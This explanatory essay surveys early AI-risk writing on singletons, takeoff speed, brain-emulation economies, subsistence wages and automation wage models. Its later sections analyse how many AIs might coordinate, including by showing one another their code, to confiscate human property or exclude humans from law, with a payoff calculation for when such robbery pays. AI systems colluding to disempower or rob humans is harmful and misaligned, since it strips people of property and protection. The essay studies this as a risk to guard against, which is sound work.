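# Slow, Competitive Catastrophes in AI Risk Writing, 2008 to 2014

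## What did these writers mean by a singleton, a fast takeoff and a multipolar outcome?

Between about 2008 and 2014, a small group of philosophers, economists and programmers developed many of the ideas about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence that later writers adopted. They usually described one machine, or the one project that owned it, getting so far ahead that it took control of the world. Some of them also described a different catastrophe, in which nobody takes control. Many digital minds compete for work and resources, and the competition itself removes whatever made the future worth having. Both scenarios rely on a few technical terms, most of which come from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford.

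Existential catastrophe is the broadest of these terms. It means an event or process that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential for a good future. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted disasters by how many people they reach and whether the victims can recover. A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be horrible, but it would not be an existential catastrophe because humanity could recover. The definition does include a world government that permanently stopped progress, roughly as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, even if nobody died. Extinction is therefore not required, which matters a good deal for the competitive scenarios because the population in some of them is enormous.

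Much of the discussion also assumed brain emulation, a technology that nobody had built. A brain emulation is software that reproduces a particular human brain. Bostrom usually called it an "upload", and the economist Robin Hanson called it an "em". *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes freezing a brain, cutting it into slices and imaging them with a scanner. Software then traces the neurons and their connections into a three-dimensional map, and a large enough computer runs the map, using models of how the individual elements behave. If the procedure works, the program has the original person's memories, skills and values.

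An emulation is also a file that can be copied, so a firm with one trained, emulated accountant can have a thousand by the afternoon, without raising or schooling the others. Faster hardware makes the accountant think faster. Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009) gives the example of an upload that lives through a subjective year in one hour, almost nine thousand times human speed. Emulations were also useful to these writers because an emulated person starts out with ordinary human motives, so anything that goes wrong in a world of emulations needs an explanation other than a machine with alien goals.

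A singleton is a world order with one decision-making power at the top. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says it must be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and must have effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. A moral code could also qualify, with no government behind it, if it spread everywhere and were detailed enough to coordinate what people do. If its followers can tell who is complying and give each other preferential treatment, holdouts may find it in their own interest to join. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

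These arrangements can all solve coordination problems for the whole world, such as stopping an arms race. A singleton could be good or bad. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that one would eventually form, and said its main danger was that if it went bad, a whole civilization would go bad with it.

A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it within hours, days or weeks, too quick for anyone else to respond. The standard scale, from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), is slightly stricter. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 6* (2014) summarises it as minutes to days for a fast takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and decades or centuries for a slow one. One example is the "transcending upload" that Bostrom described in 2002. Someone enhances an uploaded mind until it can find further improvements for itself. Each improved version is better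 at designing the next, and if the process is sudden, one mind reaches superhuman intelligence while everybody else remains about where they were. It could then invent new technologies quickly and, if it wished, stop anyone else from uploading, and the resulting world would reflect one person's preferences.

The upload in that story has acquired a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder take control of the world. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of Grace's online reading group on *Superintelligence*, a participant proposed the American atomic monopoly of 1945 as a real case. With a few bombs, more on the way and no scruples, the United States might have dominated everyone. Another participant doubted this because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a huge part of its territory, much of its army and most of its manufacturing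 in 1941 and 1942, and the loss of a few more cities might only have spurred it to overrun the rest of Europe. Grace found the atomic case plausible but pointed out that the United States was already a large fraction of the world, and that a small group would have had a much harder time. The example is contestable, but it shows that being the strongest party in the world is not enough for a decisive strategic advantage. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023), a later paper that borrows the term, requires an effective countermeasure to every move an opponent could make.

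A fast takeoff and a singleton can each occur without the other, although in the usual story the takeoff gives one project a lead and that lead produces a singleton. Two rival projects might take off in the same week, leaving neither with a decisive advantage. A singleton could also form through ordinary politics. Bostrom observed that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars, and thought that some future catastrophe might push states further in the same direction.

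A multipolar outcome is a world with advanced AI in which no single agent has taken control. In *Superintelligence 17*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, Grace (2015) noted that such an outcome may arise by default or because people arrange it for safety. The usual example is Hanson's scenario, in which emulations of ordinary people arrive before any cleverer kind of AI, a great many owners run them, and they compete for jobs as people do now. Forecasting such a world requires knowing how the agents will interact as well as what each of them wants, so writing on it draws more on economics and evolutionary biology than writing on singletons does.

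"Multipolar" describes how power is distributed at a given time, and a multipolar world may not stay that way. A participant in Grace's discussion remarked that AI research would continue in Hanson's world of emulations, so that world might not remain multipolar for very long. A singleton, by Bostrom's definition, can prevent challenges to its own position, and he thought one might last forever.

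### The people and the texts

Four writers recur in this debate. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, partly to study existential risks, according to the Alignment Forum's *existential risk* entry. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, known until 2013 as the Singularity Institute, and was the best-known advocate of the view that a takeoff would be fast and would produce a single winner. Hanson, who taught economics at George Mason University, disagreed with him on both points. Grace called Hanson perhaps the loudest proponent of the view that multipolar outcomes are more likely. Carl Shulman, a researcher who worked with both institutes, wrote about whether brain emulation might itself cause a sudden takeoff.

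They read one another closely. Bostrom cited Hanson for the economics of uploading and thanked him for comments on *The Future of Human Evolution*, so the two kinds of story did not belong to separate camps. The main texts, in order:

- 1994: Hanson's essay *If Uploads Come First*, on the economics of a world with brain emulations.
- 2002: Bostrom's *Existential Risks*, which gave the field its central definition.
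- 2004: Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution*. He had circulated a draft in May 2001, and he reissued the paper in revised form around 2009.
- 2005: Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?*, which appeared in a journal the following year.
- Late 2008: a long exchange between Hanson and Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, with posts by Shulman. LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists the posts; "foom" is slang for a very abrupt takeoff.
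- 2009: Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity*, a short survey for a handbook of philosophy.
- 2011: a live debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky in June. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the whole exchange as an electronic book in 2013.
- 2014: Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, followed by Hanson's reply, *I Still Don't Get Foom*, and by Grace's weekly reading group, which ran into 2015.

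Bostrom had drafted the competitive scenarios seven years before Hanson and Yudkowsky began arguing about takeoff.

### Three scenarios, and the sense in which they are slow

*The Future of Human Evolution* describes three scenarios. In the first, digital workers multiply faster than the economy grows, until average income falls close to the cost of staying alive. Economists call this a Malthusian condition, after Thomas Malthus, who thought population growth would always return the poor to subsistence. In the second, which Bostrom called "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers are still conscious, but those who spend time on music, friendship or play lose out to those who only work. In the third, "The Mindless Outsourcers", uploads hand over one mental function after another to specialised modules, until nobody is left who could benefit from a rich and very capable economy.

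The last two scenarios involve what can be called value erosion, the decline of what people care about because agents who give it up outcompete those who keep it. Bostrom called the losing side eudaemonic agents, those that keep consciousness and activities worth having for their own sake. The paper names only the second and third scenarios. The Malthusian argument serves as a reason to doubt that today's rising incomes will last, and whether subsistence wages are themselves a catastrophe is a further question. Bostrom declined to predict any of this. The paper's stated aim was to undermine confidence that evolution, left alone, leads somewhere good.

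A slow scenario is a multipolar outcome that becomes an existential catastrophe by accumulation, with no single event that marks the loss. In 2002 Bostrom used "whimper" for a civilization that drifts gradually but irrevocably until the things we value have disappeared or nearly disappeared, and "bang" for a relatively sudden disaster that kills everyone. The transcending upload belongs to a separate class, the "shriek", because somebody does get a future, though a very narrow one. In a typical step of the outsourcing story, an upload with accounts to do buys an hour on an arithmetic module instead of doing the sums. A takeover could in principle be dated, but in this story the loss builds up over many such purchases, each of which leaves the buyer better off and none of which ends a civilization by itself.

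"Slow" is a slightly unfortunate word for this process, because nothing in the description fixes how long it takes. In 2002 Bostrom allowed that a whimper might take relatively long to play out. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, though, he warned that the evolutionary "long run" could be quite short, above all in a world of uploads, whose numbers might double in days or less. If nothing limited their copying, he thought, incomes could fall to subsistence almost instantaneously. Hanson guessed that an emulation economy might double every week to month. By comparison, the world economy was growing by about 3 percent a year when Bostrom surveyed the subject in 2009, which means doubling in some 23 years. Doubling every month would multiply output about four thousand times in a year. On Hanson's figures, a process that needs a great deal of economic growth could therefore be over within a few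 years of the first emulations.

Even that depends on whose experience of time one uses. For uploads living a year in every hour, two calendar years would be longer than recorded human history. Some of the damage could also come early. Bostrom pointed out that a state which foresaw losing to more single-minded rivals might cut back on everything except production before any rival overtook it.

A slow scenario is different from a slow takeoff. Takeoff speed is how quickly machines go from human level to far above it. A slow scenario could follow a takeoff of any speed, as long as no single agent ends up in control, and a takeoff lasting forty years could still end in an abrupt seizure of power.

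Although the loss has no specific date, the last chance to prevent it might have one. Bostrom wrote that near-term choices may decide whether civilization goes down a track that inevitably leads to a whimper. He also wrote that the process could be difficult or impossible to halt once it had begun, and that the only feasible remedy may be to keep it from starting. If he is right, someone looking back might be able to name the year when that chance was lost. It could be the year a legislature decided that an upload may make as many copies of itself as it can pay for, which would probably have looked like a minor point of commercial law at the time.

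## Why would wages fall to subsistence in an economy of digital workers?

If the law lets an upload make as many copies of itself as it can pay for, the number of workers in a trade depends on what a copy costs and can earn, rather than on how many people have been raised and trained. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) illustrates this with an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't particularly want more people like herself but doesn't object to them either. Somebody offers to pay for a copy, which would have to start without her spouse, her paintings or her job. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which it would if its wages, plus interest on any initial savings, covered some minimum standard of living.

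If legal work pays well above that minimum, a lender can pay for a copy's brain and body, and the copy can repay the loan from its earnings. Another copy is worth making as long as the wage exceeds the minimum plus the repayments. Each new lawyer adds to the supply of legal work and lowers its price a little, so the copying continues until the wage falls to that level.

The wage would fall even if very few uploads agreed to this and most found the idea repellent and refused, provided that those who agreed were too numerous to form a cartel. Contract lawyers would soon earn close to the lowest wage that any one capable upload would accept, and a large fraction of them would be copies of that upload. Many of the old lawyers would be out of work, even though there would be more lawyers than ever. Human lawyers would have to match the uploads' price to stay in business. Hanson meant the price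 of a piece of work, so a human who spent a week on a contract would earn what an upload earned for doing it in a minute.

Hanson later told Gizmodo that the wage would fall to the cost of renting and running the hardware for one emulation, plus the cost of training an emulation for that job divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to bring in a second productive emulation to compete. If the hardware costs $2,000 a year and a $1 million training bill is spread over ten thousand copies, training adds only $100 per copy, so even the best legal education would barely raise the wage.

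A subsistence wage for a human has to cover survival and raising children. An upload doesn't eat, and its copies start out as trained adults, so its subsistence wage only has to cover hardware and electricity. That could be far less than a human needs to stay alive.

Hanson expected some obstacles to falling wages. Early uploads would lack good bodies, so janitors' jobs would be safe for longer than programmers'. A large family of near-identical minds might do badly at creative work. Wages could also stop falling early if almost no capable upload thought copies were worth making at the going wage. He doubted that this limit would hold for long, because low wages favour those content to live on them. But he did not expect uploads to become as poor as possible, because those who copied themselves wildly, just because they liked having copies, would eventually lose ground to those who invested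 for the best long-term return.

### Hanson's growth model

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (1998), put the argument into a standard model of economic growth. Output depends on four things:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including factories and education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. Hanson then split labour into L = H + U, where H is human labour and U is labour by machines intelligent enough to replace humans. Ordinary computers complement labour because they multiply its value, while machine workers substitute for humans because their labour is added to human labour.

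Suppose a computer costs P and investors want an interest rate I. Whoever buys a machine worker has to earn interest on the purchase, and also has to recover the value it loses as newer machines get cheaper. Its yearly earnings must therefore be

(I + the rate at which P is falling) × P

Nobody builds machine workers while this sum is higher than the human wage. During this time the wage is αY/H, which rises with output per person, as wages have done in modern history. Once P has fallen far enough, investors start building machine workers and keep building them until a machine and a human earn the same. From then on, the human wage equals the expression above. If interest rates hold steady, wages fall at the same rate as computer prices.

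Hanson chose numbers he considered conservative. He set α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, and assumed that the human population grows by 1.5 percent a year, general technology improves by 1 percent a year, and computer prices halve every two years. Without machine workers, the economy grows by 4.3 percent a year and doubles in 16 years. With them, it grows by 45 percent a year and doubles in 18 months, while the wage halves every two years. For wages to fall while output grows this fast, the number of workers must grow even faster. It would double about every ten months, and nearly all the workers would be machines.

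This simple version assumes that machines become able to do every human job at once. A second version ranks jobs by how large an advantage humans have in them, and computers take the jobs with the smallest advantage first. Because each job makes the others more valuable, automating some jobs raises the value of the work humans still do, and wages can rise for a long time. The eventual outcome depends on the last few jobs. If the human advantage has a ceiling, wages eventually fall nearly as fast as computer prices, but if it grows steeply enough towards the hardest jobs, wages can keep rising. Automation could also spread quickly. In one of Hanson's examples, the share of job types done by machines rises from a quarter to three quarters in four years.

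This version explains how wages could rise for two centuries and later collapse. It also makes the theory hard to test in advance, because wages rise in the early stages whether or not a collapse follows.

Hanson gave one exception, which is that customers may insist on humans for some services, perhaps for the status of being served by a person. If such jobs keep labour's exponent at 0.05 instead of zero, human wages rise with output even after machines do all other work, and the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18.

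Ten years later he retold the argument for general readers in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008). He pictured tasks as a landscape and machines as a rising sea, with gourmet cooking and elite hairdressing on the high ground. Mass-produced cars had replaced the work of saddle makers and stable hands but raised the pay of machinists and car designers, and so far the gains from machines had outweighed the losses. But a brain emulation would be about as good as a human at most things, so a small fall in its cost could flood a wide plateau of tasks all at once. People could earn good wages at any tasks that remained above the water, but if none did, most humans could not live on what their labour earned.

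Hanson's 2008 *Overcoming Bias* post *Emulations Go Foom*, included in the 2013 book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, described how the process might begin. An emulation that cost more to run than any human wage, after adjusting for speed, would have little direct commercial use. The exclusive right to make one that cost less than most human wages would be worth trillions of dollars. Hanson expected sales to begin when the cost fell well below the pay of some profession whose members were available for scanning. Regulators, customers and employers would then take months or years to adjust.

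### Horses

Bostrom made the case in *Superintelligence* by comparing human workers to horses, in a passage a blog reprinted as *Could A Similar Fate Befall The Human Species?* Carriages and ploughs made horses more productive, but cars and tractors later replaced them. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s. Owners sold many of the surplus animals to meatpackers, who turned them into dog food, leather and glue. Bostrom wrote that the possible outcomes for human workers include starvation as well as pay cuts and retraining.

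Economists often answer fears about automation with comparative advantage, the principle that someone who is worse at everything can still gain by doing what they are least bad at and trading for the rest. But the principle does not guarantee that they will earn enough to live on. A passage of economic history that the programmer Philip Greenspun (2010) quoted on a blog gives the example of working horses. After the engine arrived, there was always some wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but that wage would not have paid for its feed.

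Horses are still used in police work and, above all, for riding and racing. Bostrom thought a taste for human athletes, artists and handmade goods might preserve some human work in the same way. A concert audience may want a musician who actually experiences the music, though someone might build a machine that does. He called the comparison inexact because nobody has yet made a complete substitute for a horse. A cheap device that ran on hay and felt exactly like a horse would presumably reduce the remaining demand. Humans, unlike horses, can also own shares in the companies that make the machines replacing them.

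### Cheap machines and crowded machines

Writers on this subject often confuse the claim that human wages fall because machines are cheap with the claim that digital minds become poor because they are copied faster than the economy grows.

If a human bookkeeper competes with a digital substitute that costs $20,000 a year, and that cost halves every year, the most the bookkeeper can charge falls to $10,000 after one year and $1,250 after four. This example doesn't involve digital poverty, because the substitute could be ordinary software with no inner life.

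If an economy contains only uploads, and their population doubles every month while output doubles every year, then after a year 4,096 times as many uploads share twice the output. Average income falls to 1/2,048 of what it was, so an upload that started on $100,000 a year would earn about $49. In practice the copying would stop before then, because copies that cannot cover their costs cannot keep running. If hardware and power cost $1,000 a year for each upload, average income would fall to that level in a little over seven months.

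In Hanson's growth model, human and upload wages fall together because investors keep adding machine workers until the wage equals the cost of the computer. But a law that reserved certain jobs for humans could hold up human wages without helping the uploads. Humans who lose their wages may also have other income. After a conversation with Hanson, the economist Bryan Caplan reported on Econlib that the two had come to agree almost completely on this point. They expected wages to fall to subsistence for humans and robots alike. The robots would have to live on those wages, while the far less numerous humans might go on consuming much more.

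Settling space would postpone the crowding without preventing it. A participant in Grace's discussion under *Superintelligence 17* pointed out that the volume settlers can reach grows at most with the cube of time, while a population can grow exponentially. Suppose ships leave in every direction at the speed of light. After t years they have enclosed a sphere whose radius is proportional to t, so its volume is growing at a rate of 3/t a year, which is 30 percent in year ten and 0.3 percent in year one thousand. A population that grows by a steady 1 percent a year is growing faster than its territory after three centuries. One that doubles every month is growing faster after about four months, when the ships are less than a tenth of the way to the nearest star.

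Better technology could get more out of each region, which might keep pace with population growth for a while. Hanson acknowledged in 1994 that raw materials and new knowledge could eventually run short. But the geometry rules out only endless exponential copying at a constant standard of living. A population could stay rich if its growth slowed along with the expansion of its frontier and no members kept copying themselves faster.

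### Who owns the machines, and who pays for the copies

People with enough income from property would not be poor even if their wages were low. In Hanson's growth model, income per human can rise very fast even as wages collapse, provided that humans keep a constant fraction of all capital. In 1994 he recommended that people diversify well in advance by investing in mutual funds and real estate, and perhaps by selling fractions of their future wages. Grace similarly thought in *Superintelligence 18* that biological humans would do quite well if they had some investments, protected most of their property from thieves and clever negotiators, and did not multiply too much themselves. Those risks did not look very large to her, although whether owners could keep their property is a separate question.

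Most people today live mainly on wages, so investment income would have to make up for the steep decline in wages. *The Economic Implications of Intelligent Machines* (2009), a response to Hanson by the writer Martin Ford, put this condition under the heading "Everyone a Capitalist". Grace's notes on the wage chapter quote one way to meet it, which is for the government to buy every citizen a diversified portfolio of shares at age 18.

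Sharing income equally among humans and uploads would not necessarily help. Shulman pointed this out in a 2008 comment on *Emulations Go Foom*, which *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* reprints. If billions of uploads each live on a tiny income, an equal share could be too small to keep a human alive.

*Superintelligence* contains a more targeted idea, which *Superintelligence 17* summarises. If new minds get their resources from a common pool, whoever reproduces fastest takes the most, and the population grows until resources run out. The alternative is that offspring get their resources from their parents. Imagine two uploads with $1 million each, invested at 5 percent. One makes no copies, while the other becomes a family of a thousand. If each lineage pays for its own members, the single upload keeps an income of $50,000 a year and each member of the family gets $50. If the two fortunes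 go into a common pool, everybody, including the single upload, gets about $100 a year.

The rule therefore protects the capital of those who abstain. It barely changes the average, which is about $100 with or without the rule, because nearly everyone belongs to the large family. It doesn't keep wages up either, because Hanson's lawyer needs no money of their own when a lender will pay for a copy that can repay the loan from its own work. To keep wages up, a rule would have to ban such loans or require every copy to start with enough capital to live on.

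### Will machines remain complements?

Tyler Cowen, an economist and a colleague of Hanson's, rejected the premise. In a statement that Grace quoted alongside her summary of Bostrom's chapter, he said smart machines would always complement human labour, though whose labour they complemented would change. His example was a doctor whose real job, he thought, was a mixture of therapist, friend and motivational coach. He said people who worked well with machines would become very rich and would employ others as personal servants at decent pay.

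Cowen (2026) held to much of this in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a July talk at Google DeepMind. He still did not expect mass unemployment, because many jobs would require humans and comparative advantage would still apply. He thought gathering data for AI systems might become the largest sector after health care, even with good humanoid robots. Many more people would run experiments or serve as subjects in them. Others would travel abroad to help countries adopt AI on terms they could accept, because the customers would want a human to listen to their concerns. He expected the losers to be successful London professionals, perhaps two thirds of whom he called "toast" over 20 to 25 years, though he imagined them moving to Houston and earning $300,000 a year.

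Some of these jobs fit Hanson's exception for services that only humans can provide. A drug trial needs biological bodies, and a client who wants to deal with a person will not accept a program. Data gathering is a weaker case, since Cowen himself said we might eventually exhaust it, and an emulation with a suitable body could do it as well as the person it was copied from. Cowen's forecast is also mainly about whether people will have jobs, while the subsistence argument is about what the jobs pay, and everybody could be employed at $1,250 a year. The jobs that stay human would defeat the argument only if they were numerous enough, and valuable enough to the owners of machines, to support several billion people.

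### Models of full automation in 2025 and 2026

Recent economic models differ on whether wages would rise or fall. The economist Philip Trammell explains why in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*. In almost any model, full automation greatly raises output and greatly lowers workers' share of it. Wages depend on both, so they can rise or fall.

His examples use K for capital, including robots, L for labour, and A and B for their productivity. In the simplest, Y = AK + BL, robots substitute perfectly for people and doubling all inputs doubles output. One more worker adds B however many robots there are, so the wage stagnates. Now let Y = √(AK + BL), which means that each addition to the workforce, human or robotic, is worth less than the one before. If robots raise the sum inside the root a hundredfold, the wage falls to a tenth. Finally, let Y = (√AK + √BL)², so that people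 and robots still help each other a little. Starting from equal amounts of the two, a hundredfold rise in AK lifts the wage from 2B to 11B, even though labour's share of output drops from a half to an eleventh. Trammell's general results are these:

| If all inputs double, output | Robots are close but imperfect substitutes | Robots are perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| less than doubles | wages could go either way | wages fall |
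| doubles | wages rise | wages could go either way |
| more than doubles | wages rise | wages rise |

Adding robots is a bit like adding people. A larger population does not lower wages if tools and buildings grow in proportion and nothing important is in fixed supply. Even when a robot can do a job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity, there can be reason to hire a person instead, because that kilowatt-hour has become so valuable. But wages can also sink towards zero, even when doubling the inputs doubles output, if robot-only production improves much faster than the tools humans use and investors move their capital out of those tools.

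In Hanson's model, machine workers are perfect substitutes for human workers, the three exponents add up to only 0.77, and computers get cheaper relative to all other capital. He defended the low exponents as conservative. They are conservative for his growth estimates, but they also make the model more likely to predict that wages fall to subsistence.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computing power can do all economically valuable work. As computing power expands, labour's share of income goes to zero, and the wage for a job approaches the opportunity cost of the computing needed to reproduce it. That is what the computing could earn elsewhere, which may be much more than the electricity bill. Restrepo assumes that doubling all kinds of work doubles output and that humans and computers are interchangeable within each kind. Output then becomes linear in computing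 and labour, so an extra hour of human work adds a fixed amount and the wage levels off. It would keep falling only if the computing needed for the job kept shrinking. Fortune (2026) reported that Restrepo also thinks much of today's work may never be automated because computing has more important uses. People could therefore keep their jobs indefinitely and still have their pay limited by the price of computing.

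In other models from 2026, wages also depend on whether AI replaces or complements labour. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI raises output per worker in every case, but wages fall when AI substitutes perfectly for labour and rise when the two are complements. The paper's main calibration assumes they are complements. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) separates workers into groups. During the transition, the price of AI sets the pay of workers it can replace, who eventually move into building AI. Workers whose work complements AI earn a separate wage.

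*Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) has the most optimistic result. Autor and Kausik prove that in a competitive economy where doubling the inputs doubles output, there is a labour share at which wages peak. They estimate that the share is still above that level in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, so further automation should raise wages there. A falling labour share accounted for 16 percent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. This is evidence about partial automation in economies that still need people, a stage at which wages also rise in Hanson's model.

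Brain emulations would be close to perfect substitutes by construction, so the outcome in Trammell's table depends heavily on returns to scale. He considers it reasonable to assume that, near present conditions, doubling the inputs doubles output, because land and other natural resources take only a small share of income. But an economy with thousands of times as many workers on the same planet would be far from present conditions. Hanson's 2008 essay in IEEE Spectrum describes many billions of tiny emulations living in the volume of a single skyscraper and paying rents too high for most humans.

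## Would humans keep their property and legal protection?

Humans could collect the rent on that skyscraper. Those who owned a small share of the building, or of the land under it, could live comfortably without wages. But their income would depend on the emulations continuing to pay, and the emulations would vastly outnumber them and do all the work. In December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether the emulations would keep paying.

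In his post *Two Visions of Heritage*, Hanson expected some people to survive as "ancients" on the margins of a far-future world, many of them as uploads who had escaped biological death. He thought future agents would probably enforce limited rights, such as rights to land or sunlight, to keep the peace among themselves. Those rights would give even unproductive ancients a tiny fraction of future income, which he thought would be plenty to live on. He did not expect future agents to enforce a system that gave most future income to a few ancients. He compared it to a system in which a few consortiums own every word and concept and charge for each use, which we lack partly because nobody would enforce it.

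Under the slower of Hanson's growth guesses, output doubles every month, so the economy would be about 17 million times larger after two years. If humans together held a millionth of it, their income would be about 17 times the whole world's present income. The supply of land and sunlight would not grow that fast, so both would become more expensive relative to other goods, and a human would be safer owning some land than only cash.

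Hanson later argued that people should care more about whether robots share their laws than about whether robots share their values. In *Prefer Law to Values* he described a workshop where two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values, which he thought missed the larger point. He compared humans living among vastly more capable robots to retirees choosing a country, who look for low prices, good company and safety from theft, and hardly consider how the locals answer surveys about their values. Such humans would have few skills to sell, so they would mostly need the robots to respect their property. Hanson thought humans could prosper for a long time if the robots kept the peace with them under the same law the robots used among themselves.

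In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson responded to a paper by the philosopher David Chalmers, whose ideal was an AI that we could prove would always have benign values and would build only successors that had them too. Hanson thought it would be easier and safer to enforce retirement and bequest contracts, with which older generations could save for themselves and pay younger ones to preserve old loyalties. He argued that if courts enforced such contracts widely and consistently, later generations would hesitate to break them for fear of weakening the rest of contract law. He accepted that this might not work in every scenario.

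### Yudkowsky's question

Yudkowsky asked Hanson to explain step by step how a poor majority of AIs would reject a legal system that gave most income to a few ancients, including what the AIs would be thinking and how they would replace the system. The question is awkward for Hanson because AIs that can organise well enough to cancel large claims might also cancel small ones. Hanson replied that he would consider writing a post about rebellion against legacies.

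Some simple arithmetic suggests an answer he could have given. Suppose the ancients own a share s of all wealth, and the AIs confiscate it and divide it in proportion to what each of them already owns. Every AI's wealth then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − s). But the confiscation also sets a precedent, which gives each AI some extra chance p of losing everything in a later round. An AI that cares only about its expected wealth comes out ahead if

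(1 − p) / (1 − s) > 1, which is the same as p < s

If the ancients own 99 percent of everything, confiscation is profitable unless the AI is at least 99 percent sure of becoming a later victim. If they own a thousandth, a 1 in 500 chance is enough to deter it. So self-interest alone could lead a poor majority to reject extreme legacy claims and respect modest ones. But if the AIs are certain that no later confiscation will reach them, even the smallest human holding is worth taking if its value exceeds the cost of taking it.

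Yudkowsky's fear was close to that last case. In *Are AIs Homo Economicus?*, posted the same day as *Two Visions of Heritage*, Hanson wrote that economists understand quite well how selfish creatures can cooperate. Such creatures might have to spend somewhat more on policing, but he thought a global economy would survive. Yudkowsky answered that AIs would be much better at this than selfish humans, because an AI could monitor all its investments at once and inspect the source code of its advisers. He therefore feared even a takeoff spread over many AIs, since he thought they would have no trouble coordinating to cut humans out of their legal systems.

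Hanson had himself suggested that AIs might reveal the insides of their minds to show that they were honest or committed to a plan. This would make an AI's promise to uphold the law more believable, but it could also let a group of AIs prove to one another that they would rob the humans once and then stop.

Yudkowsky and Hanson therefore disagreed about the premise that AIs could combine against humans without endangering their own rights. Yudkowsky had identified this disagreement the day before, when he described Hanson as believing that AIs would not manage to break the old legal system together, for fear of losing its protection themselves.

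### Why a majority usually leaves a minority alone

The most careful treatment of this premise is Grace's essay *Might law save us from uncaring AI*. She had assumed that law would protect humans only while AI was about as weak as they were, but partly changed her mind. One powerful AI may well gain by robbing one useless human, but the outcome could be different when there are many of each.

Grace described law as a commitment by nearly everyone to side with whoever is under attack, so that a robber faces an opponent far stronger than the victim alone. The arrangement lasts until a majority, weighted by power, changes sides. Two obstacles make that difficult, and neither depends on human nature. Conspirators have to recruit many others before anybody reports them, and the people they approach risk punishment just for keeping quiet. A successful robbery also makes the next one easier to organise,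 so many potential members of the first majority have reason to fear that they will be in the minority robbed next.

Compassion and conformity may also keep people from robbing others, and AIs might have neither. To judge how much these matter, Grace considered groups that many people would not mind robbing, including criminals, hated minorities and the dead. She thought even these groups usually fared much better than they would without law, but she had not looked into it extensively. This is weak evidence about minds with no compassion at all, because some of the people who enforce the law for a hated minority feel compassion.

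In Grace's account, human weakness would not matter much if there were enough powerful AIs, because millions of agents of similar strength would struggle to organise a plot. Three agents that together were as strong as everyone else could do so much more easily, and an agent stronger than the rest of the world combined would not need to worry about the law.

In a world with many powerful AIs, Grace worried most about an obvious line between humans and machines. If every AI expects the others to side with the machines, nobody has to recruit conspirators in secret. And if society has no other division as clear, robbing the humans seems like a special case, so the AIs have less reason to fear that some of them will be robbed next. In the arithmetic above, this moves p towards zero. Grace therefore favoured a wide range of robots and human-robot mixtures, with trade and friendship among them,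 and warned against giving humans and machines different laws. Hanson had similarly recommended in 2010 making the difference between "them" and "us" less salient.

Emulations would blur the line between humans and machines much more than AIs designed from scratch would. They would remember being human, and some of Hanson's ancients would be emulations too. A working emulation could also expect to become obsolete, so it would have a personal reason to defend the property of those who were already obsolete, much as workers support pensions they hope to draw. The AIs Yudkowsky had in mind could redesign themselves and might never expect to retire.

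### Poor owners

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a future in which humans keep some property but are still poor. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, he wrote that most might be "idle rentiers who eke out a marginal living on their savings", or live on state subsidies. Anti-ageing medicine, virtual reality and pleasure drugs would exist, but such people might not be able to afford them. Grace, who expected humans with some capital to do well, doubted that this future was especially likely.

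Participants in her discussion were less sure that owners could keep their wealth. One pointed out that a family of uploads that spent little on competing would have to defend its wealth against families that spent more, and that those families might attack by military or political means, or through hacking or persuasion. Another proposed assuming a monopoly of power that would prevent such crimes. The first replied that any system becomes feasible under that assumption, and that explaining where the monopoly comes from leads back to a singleton.

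Humans could also lose their wealth without anybody breaking the law. In a comment under *Chalmers Reply #2*, a reader imagined a hundred trillion AIs outvoting ten billion humans to remove oxygen from the atmosphere, because it causes fires and corrodes metal. The AIs would subsidise oxygen for everyone then alive who needed it, but anyone who came later would pay the market price. According to another comment, hyperinflation could wipe out all the old wealth. In both cases, humans would still legally own their property. The same problem would arise if humans lost their influence over the state, a possibility that the 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment* develops.

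Grace's reassurance also applies only to people who own something. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay on wealth after full automation, Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have zero or negative net wealth, and that 42 percent owned no shares in 2022. The poorest half hold about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes. Trammell and Patel think a cheap house is an unusually bad asset to hold during automation, because it contributes nothing to making computers or robots, and most of its value comes from an ageing building or from being near other people. The price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, which might become valuable if solar panels and robot factories start to cover the world.

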